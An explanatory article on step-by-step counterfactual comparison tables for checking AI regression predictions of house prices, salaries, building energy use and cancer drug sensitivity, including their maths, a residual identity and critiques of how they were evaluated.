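# Step-by-step counterfactual tables for checking AI predictions of salary, energy use and drug sensitivity

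## The comparison table, the three settings and what counts as checking

A step-by-step counterfactual table explains a number that an AI model has predicted. It starts from a similar case whose true value is known, changes one attribute at a time until that case matches the one in question, and shows how much each change raises or lowers the number. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built the best-known tables of this kind in *Comparables XAI*, for predictions of house prices, salaries, building energy use, cancer cells' response to drugs, and crop yields. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, the field that tries to make the output of AI models understandable to the people who use it.

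The user is someone who has to decide whether to accept the number. Suppose a valuer has to price a 106-year-old house of 910 square feet near the centre of town, and an AI model predicts $504,600. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples the interface sets two sold houses beside it. The nearer match in size went for $600,000, and on request the table unfolds like this (bathrooms, building grade and age already agree, so they need no step):

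| | Sold house | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3: matches the house being priced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living area (sq ft) | 1,180 | 910 | 910 | 910 |
| Condition (2 to 5) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Miles to downtown | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| Change in price | | −$76,800 | +$2,800 | +$44,800 |
| Price (rounded) | $600,000 | $523,200 | $525,900 | $570,700 |

The other house sold for $710,000 and comes out at $662,300 after its own adjustments. The interface averages the two adjusted prices, giving more weight to the more similar house, and gets $620,200. The valuer can see that the model's prediction is about $116,000 below this average, and that its predictions for the two sold houses were 7.6% and 11.3% too low. She can also see that moving the house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown adds $44,800, which she may well want to question.

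Regression means predicting a number rather than a category such as "approve" or "refuse". The house being priced is the subject case, and each sold house is a comparable, a similar case whose actual value (the recorded true number) serves as a reference. The residual is the actual value minus the AI prediction for the same case, so the first comparable's residual is $600,000 minus $554,400, or $45,600. The subject case's actual value is unknown, so its residual is too, and the table can offer only indirect evidence about that residual. The 910-square-foot house in step 1 is a counterfactual, a hypothetical case made by changing one or more attributes of a given case. An adjustment is the change in value that goes with each changed attribute. The whole series from comparable to subject case is a trace, which a program fits to the AI model's own predictions.

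### Where the format comes from

Property appraisers have worked this way for decades. They lay out the subject property and recent sales side by side in a "sales comparison grid", correct each sale price for the differences, and reconcile the corrected prices into one value. In *The Analytical Foundations of Adjustment Grid Methods*, Colwell, Cannaday and Wu (1983) found three versions of this practice in the appraisal literature, none with clearly stated foundations. They also found a rival approach, which fits a regression to market data.

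The current rules of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, show roughly what an appraiser must do to complete the grid. Fannie Mae's *Comparable Sales* requires at least three completed sales. *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) sets no cap on the size of an adjustment, but each one must reflect how the market reacts to the difference. An appraiser may not, for example, apply a rule of thumb of $20 per square foot where market analysis indicates $100. The final value must also lie within the range of the adjusted prices.

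Zhang and colleagues kept the layout of the appraiser's grid but took the adjustments from the AI model alone, with no separate market evidence. Unlike an appraiser's grid, their table is therefore only partly a second opinion, since the actual values of the comparables come from outside the model but the adjustments do not.

Computer science also has a tradition of arguing from precedents, called case-based reasoning. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes how a system solves a new problem by finding a similar past case and reusing its solution, much as a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks ago starts from that patient's diagnosis. According to the paper, typical case-based methods are distinctive because they can adapt the old solution to the new circumstances. The adjustment columns similarly adapt a past case's number to the new case.

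The word "counterfactual" entered the field through *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by stating how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to differ. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They argued that such statements could help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one. Most later work has pursued the last of these, which researchers call recourse. This includes StEP, which Zhang and colleagues regard as close to their own method. StEP produces a series of counterfactuals, intended as small steps that a person could take towards a better result.

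The rejected applicant wants to know which attributes would produce a desired outcome, whereas the valuer checking a prediction has fixed attributes and wants to know whether the predicted number is right. Wachter and colleagues' caution in the 2017 proposal still applies here, that a counterfactual describes what the decision-maker believes, which need not match reality or rest on any causal knowledge. The $76,800 that the valuer's table deducts for a smaller living area is a change in the model's prediction, and buyers might deduct a different amount.

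### Salary, energy use and drug sensitivity

For each setting, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 80% of a public dataset and reported two measures of accuracy. The mean absolute error is how far predictions are from the actual values, on average. R² is the share of the variation in actual values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for every case. For house prices, the mean absolute error was $107,800 and R² was 0.78.

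The salary model was trained on the 2024 developer survey of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its six attributes are country, education level, years of work experience, work mode (remote, hybrid or in person), size of the organisation, and job title. Only experience is numeric. The others are categories, including 61 countries and 33 job titles, so a step in the trace will often be a jump from one label to another. The model's mean error was $22,000, and its R² of 0.68 was the lowest of the five models. In the example table, cutting a comparable's experience from nine years to seven lowers the salary by $2,100, about a tenth of the mean error. The actual salaries are also survey answers, so their accuracy depends on what people chose to report.

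The energy data come from a forecasting contest that ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, held in 2019. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020) describes hourly readings from 2,380 meters in 1,448 buildings at 16 sites, with 73% of the buildings on university campuses. The contest had a practical purpose, because the energy saved by insulation or new equipment can be worked out only by predicting what the building would have used without it, and a bad prediction gives a wrong saving. The organisers left the data largely uncleaned to keep the task realistic, so some of the "actual values" may reflect meter faults.

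Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem to five attributes: primary use, building size, air temperature, hour of the day, and whether the day is a weekday. Their example starts from an educational building of 18,500 square feet that used 2 kWh in an hour around midnight at the weekend. Changing the day to a weekday subtracts 0.07 kWh, shrinking the building to 14,200 square feet subtracts 0.15, and raising the temperature from 23.3 to 32.2 °F adds 0.46. After rounding, the result is 2.3 kWh, the same as the AI prediction. The model's mean error was 0.22 kWh and its R² was 0.95. That error is surprisingly small, because some meters in the collection record so much more than others that the contest scored entries on a logarithmic scale to keep the large ones from dominating. The 0.22 may be a logarithmic figure with the wrong unit attached. Either way, it is a poor guide to the model's likely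 error for a large building.

The drug sensitivity data come from the Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer project (GDSC), which tests drugs on cell lines, populations of tumour cells grown in culture. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Drug Sensitivity* describes the procedure. Technicians place cells in small wells, usually wait a day, add the drug at a series of doses, and after 72 hours measure how many cells are still alive. A program then fits an S-shaped curve to the results and calculates the IC50, the concentration that halves the cells' growth or survival. A low IC50 means the cell line is sensitive to the drug. As of October 2023, GDSC listed 333,292 IC50 values in the older of its two datasets and 243,466 in the newer one.

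The table for this setting has seven attributes: the drug, the tissue the cells came from, whether their DNA repair is stable, the growth medium, whether the cells grow attached to a surface or in suspension, the drug's molecular target, and that target's pathway. In the example, the drug is uprosertib and the comparable is a stomach cell line with an IC50 of 54.6 micromolar (µM). Switching the tissue to soft tissue lowers the IC50 by 2.5, switching from suspended to attached growth lowers it by 9.9, and switching the medium raises it by 2.5. The result is 44.7 µM, while the AI predicted 45.4. The medium is the liquid in the dish, so that step has no counterpart in a patient. GDSC's *Help and Documentation* describes the screens as a way to test and generate hypotheses that need further validation before anyone draws clinical conclusions, so the person checking such a prediction is a researcher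 choosing what to test next.

The drug model reached an R² of 0.82 with a mean error of 75.3 µM, which is more than either IC50 in the example. The wide range of IC50 values explains much of this. *Predicting drug activity against cancer cells by random forest models*, which used the 2016 release of the same data, gives a range from 0.00005 µM to 400,000 µM. An error of 75 µM is negligible at the top of that range but very large for a potent drug, and the average combines both cases. GDSC itself stores IC50 as a logarithm, and an error on that scale means the prediction is off by some factor. The actual IC50 is also an estimate, taken from a curve fitted to the measurements. When the highest dose leaves more than half of the cells alive, the curve has to extend beyond the data, and the resulting IC50 can be both very high and very inaccurate.

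### Four things that checking can mean

People who say that a table "helps users check the AI" may mean different things. The simplest is that users' final estimates are closer to the actual value when they have the table. Error detection is narrower and means noticing that a particular prediction is badly wrong and departing from it. Calibrated trust is judged over many cases. Reliance is how far a person's final answer follows the AI, and trust is calibrated when reliance is higher where the AI is right and lower where it is wrong. Following the AI when it is wrong is overreliance. Model understanding is the ability to say what the model would predict for a new or changed case, whether or not that prediction is accurate.

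A table can improve a user's estimates and her understanding of the model and still lead her to accept a serious mistake. For example, a salary analyst might assess ten employees with a model that is off by $2,000 on nine of them and by $60,000 on the tenth. Without a table, she only partly trusts the model, so she adjusts the nine good predictions with her own guesses and ends up $15,000 off on each. She rejects the tenth as absurd, and her own estimate is off by $10,000. Her average error is $14,500. With a table whose steps all look reasonable, she accepts all ten predictions, and her average error falls to $7,800. She may also have learned the model's habits well enough to predict its answer for the tenth employee.

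Zhang and colleagues measured the first of these achievements. Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the actual value (a 90% credible interval), and the researchers used it to work out how accurate and how certain each person was. Participants also rated how helpful and easy to use the table was. They did not have to flag bad predictions or guess what the model would predict for a changed case, and the researchers did not analyse how closely answers followed the AI. The paper concludes that the tables improve "user understanding", but its evidence for this is mainly that participants made better estimates of prices and salaries.

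The settings also differ in how much they were tested. For all five, a program compared the tables' estimates with the actual values and with the AI's predictions. Twenty-five students worked through cases from three of the settings while thinking aloud, and 330 people recruited online took part in a controlled experiment on two. Energy was left out of that experiment after participants in a pilot struggled with the subject. Five property professionals were also interviewed, but only about house prices.

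| Setting | Computation | Think-aloud sessions | Controlled experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy use | Yes | Yes | Pilot only |
| Drug sensitivity | Yes | No | No |
| House price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crop yield | Yes | No | No |

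## What the table calculates and which errors it can show

Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the table, all of which start from the recorded values of the comparables. Only the last two use the AI model to get from those values to the subject case, so a disagreement between the table and the AI prediction means different things in different versions.

### Four routes from known cases to an estimate

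Let f be the AI model, s the subject case and c a comparable. Then f(s) and f(c) are the model's predictions for the two cases, and y(c) is the comparable's actual value.

The simplest version averages the actual values, giving each comparable a weight q(c) for its similarity to the subject case:

estimate = Σ q(c) × y(c) ÷ Σ q(c)

For the 910-square-foot house, the $600,000 sale has a weight of 46% and the $710,000 sale has a weight of 54%, so the weighted average is $659,400. Both sold houses are larger than the 910-square-foot house, and the average does not adjust for the difference.

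Linear regression on the comparables does make one. It fits a straight-line formula to their actual values and applies it to the attributes x₁, x₂ and so on of the subject case:

estimate = w₁ × x₁(s) + w₂ × x₂(s) + … + b

Each weight w is the change in value per unit of an attribute, and b is a constant. Six attributes and a constant make seven unknowns, but participants in the controlled experiment saw at most four comparables. Infinitely many sets of weights fit those comparables perfectly, so the software must use another rule to choose one. In the tutorial that participants read, the regression adds $18,600 per thousand square feet of living area. The step-by-step table for the same house deducts $76,800 for 270 square feet, or about $284,000 per thousand, which is about fifteen times the regression's rate.

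The third version, linear adjustments, brings in the AI model by way of LIME, a widely used explanation method. A program invents many cases close to the comparable, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a straight-line formula to those predictions. The weights then serve as rates for adjusting the comparable:

adjusted value = y(c) + w₁ × [x₁(s) − x₁(c)] + w₂ × [x₂(s) − x₂(c)] + …

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a $500,000 house that is 500 square feet smaller than the subject house and three miles closer to downtown. At $20,000 per thousand square feet and −$5,000 per mile, the adjustments are +$10,000 and −$15,000, so the adjusted price is $495,000. The paper prints $505,000, which is a sign error. The interface then averages the adjusted values of all comparables, using the same similarity weights as before.

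A line fitted around the comparable is accurate only near it. If the model's predictions level off above a certain size, the line keeps rising and the adjusted value is too high. Trace adjustments, the fourth version, replace the single line with a chain of short lines, so the slope can change where the slope of the model's predictions changes.

### How the program fits a trace

The chain runs from the comparable to the subject case through a few hypothetical cases, p₁, p₂ and so on. Between two neighbours the value follows a straight line with its own weights, and adjoining lines have to meet, which settles every constant after the first. The program must find the weights and also the hypothetical cases themselves. It begins with small random numbers and improves them by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that each aim to lower a penalty. The penalty is a weighted sum of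 five terms:

| Term | What the program penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The gap between the value on the trace and the AI's prediction for the same case | 1 |
| Sparsity | The sizes of all attribute changes, added up over all steps | 10 |
| Disjointness | The number of steps in which an attribute changes, taken for the attribute that changes most often | 10 |
| Monotonicity | Reversals, where an attribute or the value moves one way in one step and back in the next | 1 |
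| Evenness | The spread of the value changes around their average | 1 |

If v(x) is the value on the trace, the faithfulness term is |f(x) − v(x)| and the evenness term is Σ(Δv − mean Δv)². The monotonicity term multiplies each pair of consecutive changes and counts the product only when it is negative. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by trying different values on house prices.

The sparsity and disjointness terms penalise detours and repeated changes, but they do not by themselves force the trace to change one attribute per step, as the published tables do. If no attribute reverses direction, the sparsity penalty is the same whether the attributes change one per step or all at once, because the absolute changes add up to the same total. Changing them all at once also satisfies disjointness, since each attribute changes exactly once.

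Monotonicity seems to affect the order of the steps in the published tables. Their adjustments have mixed signs, so the value must change direction at least once. In the house, energy, drug and crop tables, it does so exactly once, because all the deductions come before the additions.

More important for checking, the program can select a tidier trace that deviates from the AI's predictions if this lowers the other four penalties by enough. Zhang and colleagues give no formal proof that the deviation is bounded.

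A trace also differs from most step-by-step counterfactual methods in where it starts and ends. The tool in *ViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020), for example, starts from the case in question and changes one attribute at a time, always choosing the change with the largest effect, until a classifier's decision flips, such as from "reject" to "accept". A trace also changes one attribute at a time, but it starts from a different case whose actual value is on record, and that value makes the trace usable as a check.

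### Reading the energy table

In the energy example, the steps for weekday, building size and temperature change an educational building's starting value of 2 kWh by −0.07, −0.15 and +0.46 kWh. The interface shows 2, 1.9 and 2.3 kWh after these steps. If the starting value were exactly 2, the last figure would be 2.24, so the interface must have rounded the starting value too.

The temperature step is the largest, at about twice the model's reported mean error of 0.22, if that figure is in kWh. Its direction is also odd, because one would expect a building to need less energy as the air warms from nine degrees below freezing to the freezing point. There may be a good reason, such as gas heating and a meter that records only electricity, but the table does not show one.

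The AI predicted 2 kWh for the comparable, which equals the comparable's actual value to the accuracy shown. A trace that starts from that value and follows the model must end at the model's own prediction for the subject case, so the match at 2.3 kWh does not confirm that prediction.

### Why the evidence comes from the residual

The same holds in general. Suppose a trace is perfectly faithful, so that every hypothetical case has exactly the value that the AI model predicts for it. Each adjustment is then the difference between two neighbouring predictions, and when one adds them up, everything in between cancels:

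[f(p₁) − f(c)] + [f(p₂) − f(p₁)] + … + [f(s) − f(pₙ)] = f(s) − f(c)

The interface adds this sum to the comparable's actual value:

adjusted value = y(c) + f(s) − f(c) = f(s) + [y(c) − f(c)]

The adjusted comparable equals the AI's prediction for the subject case, f(s), plus the comparable's residual. Zhang and colleagues do not state this identity, but it follows from their definitions and holds for any number of steps in any order. The residual gives a user all the numerical evidence about whether f(s) is too high or too low, and she can read it from the table's error row without opening the trace.

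The value of this evidence depends on whether the model errs in the same direction on similar cases. Suppose residuals average zero and all have the same variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, including the unknown residual of the subject case. The AI prediction alone then has a mean squared error of σ². If one corrects it by the plain average residual of k comparables, the mean squared error becomes

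σ² × [1 + (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k − 2ρ]

The middle fraction is the noise from the comparables' residuals, and 2ρ reflects the error they share with the subject case. The whole expression is smaller than σ² only if ρ is greater than 1/(k + 1). Both this condition and the identity follow from Zhang and colleagues' definitions, but neither appears in their paper.

With one comparable, ρ must exceed 1/2 for the table's estimate to be more accurate than the AI's. With two it must exceed 1/3, and with four, 1/5. If ρ is 0.4, using one comparable makes the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) about 10% larger than the AI's, while using four makes it about 13% smaller. The table always applies the whole correction, but a user who knew ρ would do better by applying only part of it. The best fraction is kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of comparables. For one comparable,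 this equals ρ.

Zhang and colleagues do not report this correlation for any of their five models, but it is likely to be high in some cases and low in others. Missing attributes raise it. Zhang and colleagues note in their tutorial that neighbourhood can influence a house price although the table omits it, so if the subject house and its comparables are in the same expensive neighbourhood, the model will undervalue all of them and the comparables' residuals will show this. A general drift helps even more. If salaries have risen since the training data were collected and the comparables are recent, their residuals will be positive on average, and even one comparable can be useful. Training on the comparables themselves can lower the correlation, because the model will tend to have small residuals on them whatever its errors on new cases.

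The recorded value can also be wrong. The second comparable in the energy table is a 4,000-square-foot educational building with a recorded use of 0 kWh, for which the AI predicted 0.2. The energy data may contain meter faults, so the residual could just as easily come from a broken meter as from a mistake by the model.

### The published tables against the identity

In the drug example, the comparable's actual IC50 is 54.6 µM and the AI predicted 50, so the residual is 4.6. The AI predicted 45.4 for the subject case, so a faithful trace would end at 45.4 + 4.6 = 50.0 µM, a warning that the prediction may be too low. But the displayed adjustments sum to −9.9, although the AI's two predictions differ by only 4.6. The table therefore ends at 44.7 µM, and a reader would conclude that the AI is about right or very slightly too high. One row still gives the warning by showing that the AI was 8.4%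 too low on the comparable, but the table's final figure contradicts it.

The same calculation is possible for the other examples where Zhang and colleagues print all the necessary numbers. House prices are in thousands of dollars.

| Example | Actual value of comparable | AI prediction for comparable | AI prediction for subject case | Adjusted value shown | Adjusted value if faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
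| Drug sensitivity (µM) | 54.6 | 50.0 | 45.4 | 44.7 | 50.0 |
| Energy, first comparable (kWh) | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Energy, second comparable (kWh) | 0 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 910-sq-ft house, first comparable | 600 | 554.4 | 504.6 | 570.7 | 550.2 |
| 910-sq-ft house, second comparable | 710 | 630 | 504.6 | 662.3 | 584.6 |
| House in a practice round | 455 | 440.9 | 437.3 | 434.1 | 451.4 |
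| House in a test round, first comparable | 519 | 496.8 | 376.8 | 363.6 | 399.0 |

In four of the seven rows, the displayed value lies on the wrong side of the AI's prediction. For example, the test-round screen suggests the AI's prediction of $376,800 is too high, while the residual suggests it is too low. For the 910-square-foot house, the displayed value is on the correct side but too far from the prediction. Faithful traces would give a weighted average of about $568,800, $64,200 above the AI's prediction, but the table shows a gap of almost $116,000.

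These figures need some caution because they are rounded values from pictures of the interface. The tutorials for linear adjustments and for trace adjustments show identical numbers for the 910-square-foot house, which two different methods are unlikely to produce, so at least that picture is a demonstration. Rounding may explain part of the energy gap, but not the gaps of $17,300 in the practice round or 5.3 µM in the drug table. The seven columns don't show how the average trace performs, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately on data. They do show that a neat table can end far enough from the faithful value to reverse its message, and that a program could catch this by comparing the sum of the adjustments with f(s) − f(c).

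### What the individual steps can add

If the steps cancel in the total, they can only be useful for what a person learns from each one. The user can compare each change in the model's prediction with what she knows about houses.

The model's mean error gives little guidance on how accurate a step is. For the 910-square-foot house, the living-area and distance steps are $76,800 and $44,800, while the mean error is $107,800. The largest drug step is 9.9 µM, while the mean error is 75.3 µM. A step much smaller than the mean error can still be accurate, because neighbouring predictions may share most of their error, which cancels in the difference. On the assumptions above, the error of a difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ², the variance of a single prediction's error, only if the correlation ρ between the two errors exceeds 1/2. A hypothetical case has no actual value, so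 nobody can directly check how much error its prediction shares with its neighbour's.

The size of a step can also depend on the order of the steps. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a model on the passengers of the Titanic and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 96% chance of survival. They started from the model's average prediction and fixed one attribute at a time. When they fixed ticket class before age, travelling second class lowered his predicted chance by 6.6 percentage points and being two years old raised it by 81.2. When they fixed age first, age added 26.6 points and second class added 48. Both pairs sum to 74.6. The effect of second class changes sign because, in the model, it depends on the passenger's age.

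The energy table could hide a similar dependence on the order of the steps. Suppose the model's temperature effect grows in proportion to the building's size. The trace shrinks the building first, and the warmer air then adds 0.46 kWh. If the temperature step came first, the same warming would add 0.60 kWh, and shrinking the building would subtract 0.29 kWh instead of 0.15. A user who asked how much temperature affects the prediction would therefore get a different answer depending on the order, which the program sets partly for tidiness.

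The standard remedy is to average each attribute's effect over every possible order. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) describes how Shapley values, from game theory, do this to remove the arbitrariness of sequential replacement. The variant closest to a trace is baseline SHAP, which measures effects from a single reference case, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) explains. Here that case would be the comparable. According to *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Shapley values relative to a baseline keep completeness, meaning that they still add up to f(s) − f(c). The residual identity therefore still holds. But three differing attributes already have six possible orders and seven have 5,040, and the averages no longer describe a sequence of cases that a person can follow. An interface could keep the trace and add the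 range of each adjustment across several orders, much as Gosiewska and Biecek do with error bars for their explanations.

Some hypothetical cases could not exist. The drug table has separate rows for the drug's name, its molecular target and the target's pathway. The drug stays the same in the published example, but if the comparable had involved another drug, a trace with one change per step would have to pass through a drug with the wrong target. The model will return a number for this impossible compound, but its training data contain nothing like it. A property valuer whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed raised a milder worry, that in-between houses have no market price and that adjusting from them may increase uncertainty. These problems don't affect the total of a faithful trace, because the in-between predictions cancel, but they can affect the individual adjustments.

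Some model errors carry over to every comparable's adjusted value. Suppose a salary model wrongly adds $60,000 for hybrid work in one country, and the subject case is a hybrid employee there. Every comparable works in person, and the model predicts all their salaries correctly. The residuals are zero, so every adjusted salary equals the AI's prediction, which is $60,000 too high. Because all the adjusted salaries contain the same f(s) and differ only by their residuals, their agreement is not independent support for the prediction, though a user may well take it that way. The only visible sign of the error is the +$60,000 beside the step from in-person to hybrid work, and only someone who knows roughly what hybrid work is worth will recognize it as wrong.

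### An ideal reasoner and a real one

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a general argument that explanations of this kind contain nothing new. Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of attributes, prediction and true outcome occurs, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and always picks the best action. They prove that if she already has the attributes and the prediction, an explanation calculated from those two cannot improve her expected result.

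Anyone who has the attributes and the prediction can produce the explanation herself, and anyone who also has the explanation can ignore it. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that if one can produce signal B from signal A without further information about the truth, B cannot support better decisions than A. His theorem applies in both directions here, which proves that the attributes and prediction support equally good decisions with or without the explanation. By the same reasoning, even the AI prediction adds nothing for this person if she has all the model's inputs.

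The theorem also covers the comparison table. Once the collection of known cases and the rule for selecting comparables are fixed, the subject case's attributes determine everything in the table, including the comparables' actual values. The ideal decision-maker has no use for known cases because she already knows all the statistics she could learn from them. A valuer doesn't know them all, so she learns something new about the market and the model from a $600,000 sale for which the AI predicted $554,400. The adjustments add no further fact of this kind, but they give her the results of a calculation with f that she could not do in her head.

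Guo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about people in general, that an explanation can help only users who fall short of the ideal. They describe several ways users can fall short. A person may perceive the attributes imprecisely and find the explanation easier to use. Or she may have sound beliefs but act on them erratically, in which case an explanation can help her judge whether the prediction is correct. Someone with no knowledge of the subject has nothing to compare the explanation with and would need direct information about correctness, such as the probability that the AI is right. The participants who struggled in the energy pilot may have been close to that position. The temperature step could hardly have alerted them to a mistake, but an error row showing that the AI was far off on similar buildings could have.

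In an example with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn about a patient's heart from the explanation alone. The reasoner could learn more from similar cases than from LIME weights or SHAP, an explanation method based on Shapley values, but far less from any of these than from the full patient data. This is consistent with the idea that a table's known cases matter more than its arithmetic.

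Their reanalysis covers an older experiment in which people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Compared with no explanation, highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a margin of error that overlaps the other two. Some of the benefit evidently came from something other than the content of the explanation, so better performance alone doesn't show that the content helped.

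Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets a stricter condition, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. The AI draws a path through it, and the person can check the path by following it, which is much quicker than solving the maze. They list 29 tasks from earlier studies and find only five in which, thanks to the explanation, a person with AI help clearly outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. Those five are also the only tasks whose explanations they classify as allowing verification. The match is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results.

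A comparison table can't prove a prediction correct the way the line through the maze proves a solution, because the subject case's actual value is missing and nothing on the screen establishes it. Salary predictions also have what Fok and Weld call irreducible uncertainty. Two people who match on all six attributes in the table can earn very different amounts, so even a perfect check of the model's reasoning would leave much of the error in place. Fok and Weld also describe the trap of an answer that is plausible but wrong, and any user who found $60,000 believable in the hybrid-work example would fall into it.

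They do treat verification as a matter of degree, though. A drawing that showed 90% of the path might still save enough effort to be useful. Similarly, a trace can make part of the check easier by breaking one large question ("is $504,600 right?") into several small ones that a knowledgeable person can answer. Few valuers would accept $44,800 for 0.05 miles, especially as the practice-round table adds only $8,000 for a move of 1.16 miles. But the prediction could still be right for the wrong reason, and a valuer who rejects the step still has to work out the correct price herself.

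Guo and colleagues explicitly disagree with Fok and Weld. They argue that verifiability matters only so far as the explanation directly reveals the true answer, and that other information can help because it is correlated with the truth. For example, stating the AI's overall accuracy doesn't verify any particular answer, but it may help people use their own knowledge better. The residual supports their view. It proves nothing about the subject case, but it shifts the odds if similar cases share their errors. The 1/(k + 1) condition determines when that shift is large enough to act on in full. The steps fit Fok and Weld's account better, because they are useless to someone who cannot judge them.

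Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters much less than verifiability for a single decision. This is their most troubling point for trace adjustments, because Zhang and colleagues designed the trace to follow the AI model as closely as its other goals allow. The more closely it does so, the less the adjusted value can differ from the AI's prediction, apart from the residual. An appraiser who takes her adjustments from market evidence gives up that faithfulness, but if the model overvalues hybrid work or a few yards of distance, her adjusted values will differ from its prediction. A reader can then see the AI's mistake in the final figure without checking the steps.

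## Tests of the tables on data, without people

A single table can mislead in either direction, so it matters how the format performs over many cases. Zhang and colleagues computed this for all five datasets. For each dataset, a program built the four versions of the table while they varied the number of comparables from one to eight and their distance from the subject case. They calculated distance by rescaling every attribute to a common spread and adding up the differences.

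The program scored each version on three outcomes, where lower is better. Prediction error is the average gap between the table's final estimate and the actual value. Unfaithfulness is the average gap between that estimate and the AI's prediction for the subject case. The third outcome, which Zhang and colleagues call "uncertainty bounds", is the width of the range from the lowest to the highest comparable. For linear and trace adjustments, the program calculated this range from the adjusted values.

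### Results for salary, energy use and drug sensitivity

On house prices, trace adjustments did best on all three outcomes and linear adjustments came second. Regression on the comparables did about as badly as the plain weighted average. Zhang and colleagues report the same trend for the other datasets. In all of them, adding comparables lowered the error and the unfaithfulness of every version, and widened the range. The settings differ in what happened when the comparables became less similar to the subject case:

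| Setting | Error and unfaithfulness with more distant comparables | Range with more distant comparables |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Rise, but trace adjustments stay lowest | Widens, but trace adjustments stay narrowest |
| Energy use | Rise for the other versions, stay flat for trace adjustments | Widens for the other versions, stays flat for trace adjustments |
| Drug sensitivity | Hardly change | Widens |

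House prices and crop yields behaved like salaries.

The result for energy should be flat if the trace is faithful, because distance can then affect the estimate only through the comparable's residual. The energy model has an R² of 0.95, and its residuals are probably small for near and distant buildings alike. The salary model has an R² of 0.68 and larger residuals, which are presumably less informative about the subject case when they come from a very different employee. Even if four comparables have residuals of the usual size that are completely unrelated to the subject case's, a faithful table's typical error is only about 12% above the AI's own. A larger rise would mean that the residuals grow with distance or that the trace no longer matches the model.

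For the drug data, Zhang and colleagues suggest that all the selected comparables were similar enough to be useful. Another possible explanation is that distance is a poor measure of similarity here. All seven attributes in the drug table are categories, so a program must convert them to numbers before it can measure how far "stomach" is from "soft tissue". Under many such codes, a change of drug counts for about as much as a change of growth medium, although the drug can alter the IC50 by a factor of thousands. Because the range widened while accuracy stayed the same, a researcher who took a wide range as a warning would distrust tables that were no worse than the rest.

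### How a table that only repeats the AI would score

A fifth version that had no comparables and simply printed the AI's prediction a second time would be no help to someone checking that prediction, yet it would win on two of the three outcomes and probably at least tie on the third. Its unfaithfulness would be zero and its range would have no width. Its prediction error would be the AI's own mean error, which is $107,800 for house prices. The house-price chart leaves out the AI alone, but its scale for prediction error runs from about $110,000 to $140,000, so none of the four real versions seems to have been clearly more accurate than the AI.

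Another problem with the unfaithfulness score is that even a perfect trace ends one residual away from the AI's prediction. The score therefore combines the program's failure to follow the model, which is a fault, with the residual, which is evidence that a user needs. The published drug table lost that warning, yet its score of 0.7 µM is lower, and so better, than the 4.6 µM a faithful trace would have scored. Subtracting the comparables' average residual from the estimate before comparing it with the AI's prediction would remove this problem.

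The residuals also explain why unfaithfulness falls as the number of comparables grows, since positive and negative ones partly cancel.

As for the range, one comparable gives a width of zero and each further comparable can only widen it or leave it unchanged. A narrow range is an advantage if it still contains the actual value, but Zhang and colleagues report only the width. One can work out roughly how often a faithful table's range would succeed. Its adjusted values differ only by the comparables' residuals, so the actual value lies inside the range when the subject case's own residual falls between the smallest and the largest of them. If that residual is equally likely to take any place in the order, the probability for k comparables is

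(k − 1) ÷ (k + 1)

This is 33% for two comparables, 60% for four and 78% for eight. Reaching 90% takes 19 comparables. Anyone who used the range of three or four adjusted values as a 90% credible interval would be badly overconfident, and more so if the model had trained on the comparables and fitted them unusually well.

A more useful test would take the tenth of cases on which the AI is most wrong and count how often the table's estimate is on the same side of the AI's prediction as the true value. This would measure whether the table contains a usable warning of the AI's largest errors. Averages over all cases can hide this, because the AI does reasonably well on most of them.

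### What tidy steps cost

A trace also has to be readable, and the program gives up some faithfulness to make it so. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off only on house prices. They kept the weight on faithfulness at 1, raised the weight on each of the other four penalties in turn, and examined how the traces changed.

Increasing the weight on sparsity, which penalises the total size of the attribute changes, reduced the number of adjustments but also reduced faithfulness. Beyond a weight of 10 the number of adjustments fell only slowly, so the researchers chose 10. Increasing the weight on disjointness, which penalises changing the same attribute repeatedly, had a similar effect up to 10, but faithfulness fell sharply above that, so they chose 10 again. Evenness improved a great deal at a weight of 1 and little after that, while faithfulness kept falling, so they chose 1.

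Monotonicity was the exception. According to the main text, raising its weight left the number of reversals practically unchanged and still made the traces less faithful, although a caption in the appendix describes a decrease in reversals. Zhang and colleagues suspect that house prices already move fairly consistently with each attribute, and they chose a weight of 1 to limit the loss of faithfulness. If the main text is right, a weight of 0 would have been better for house prices.

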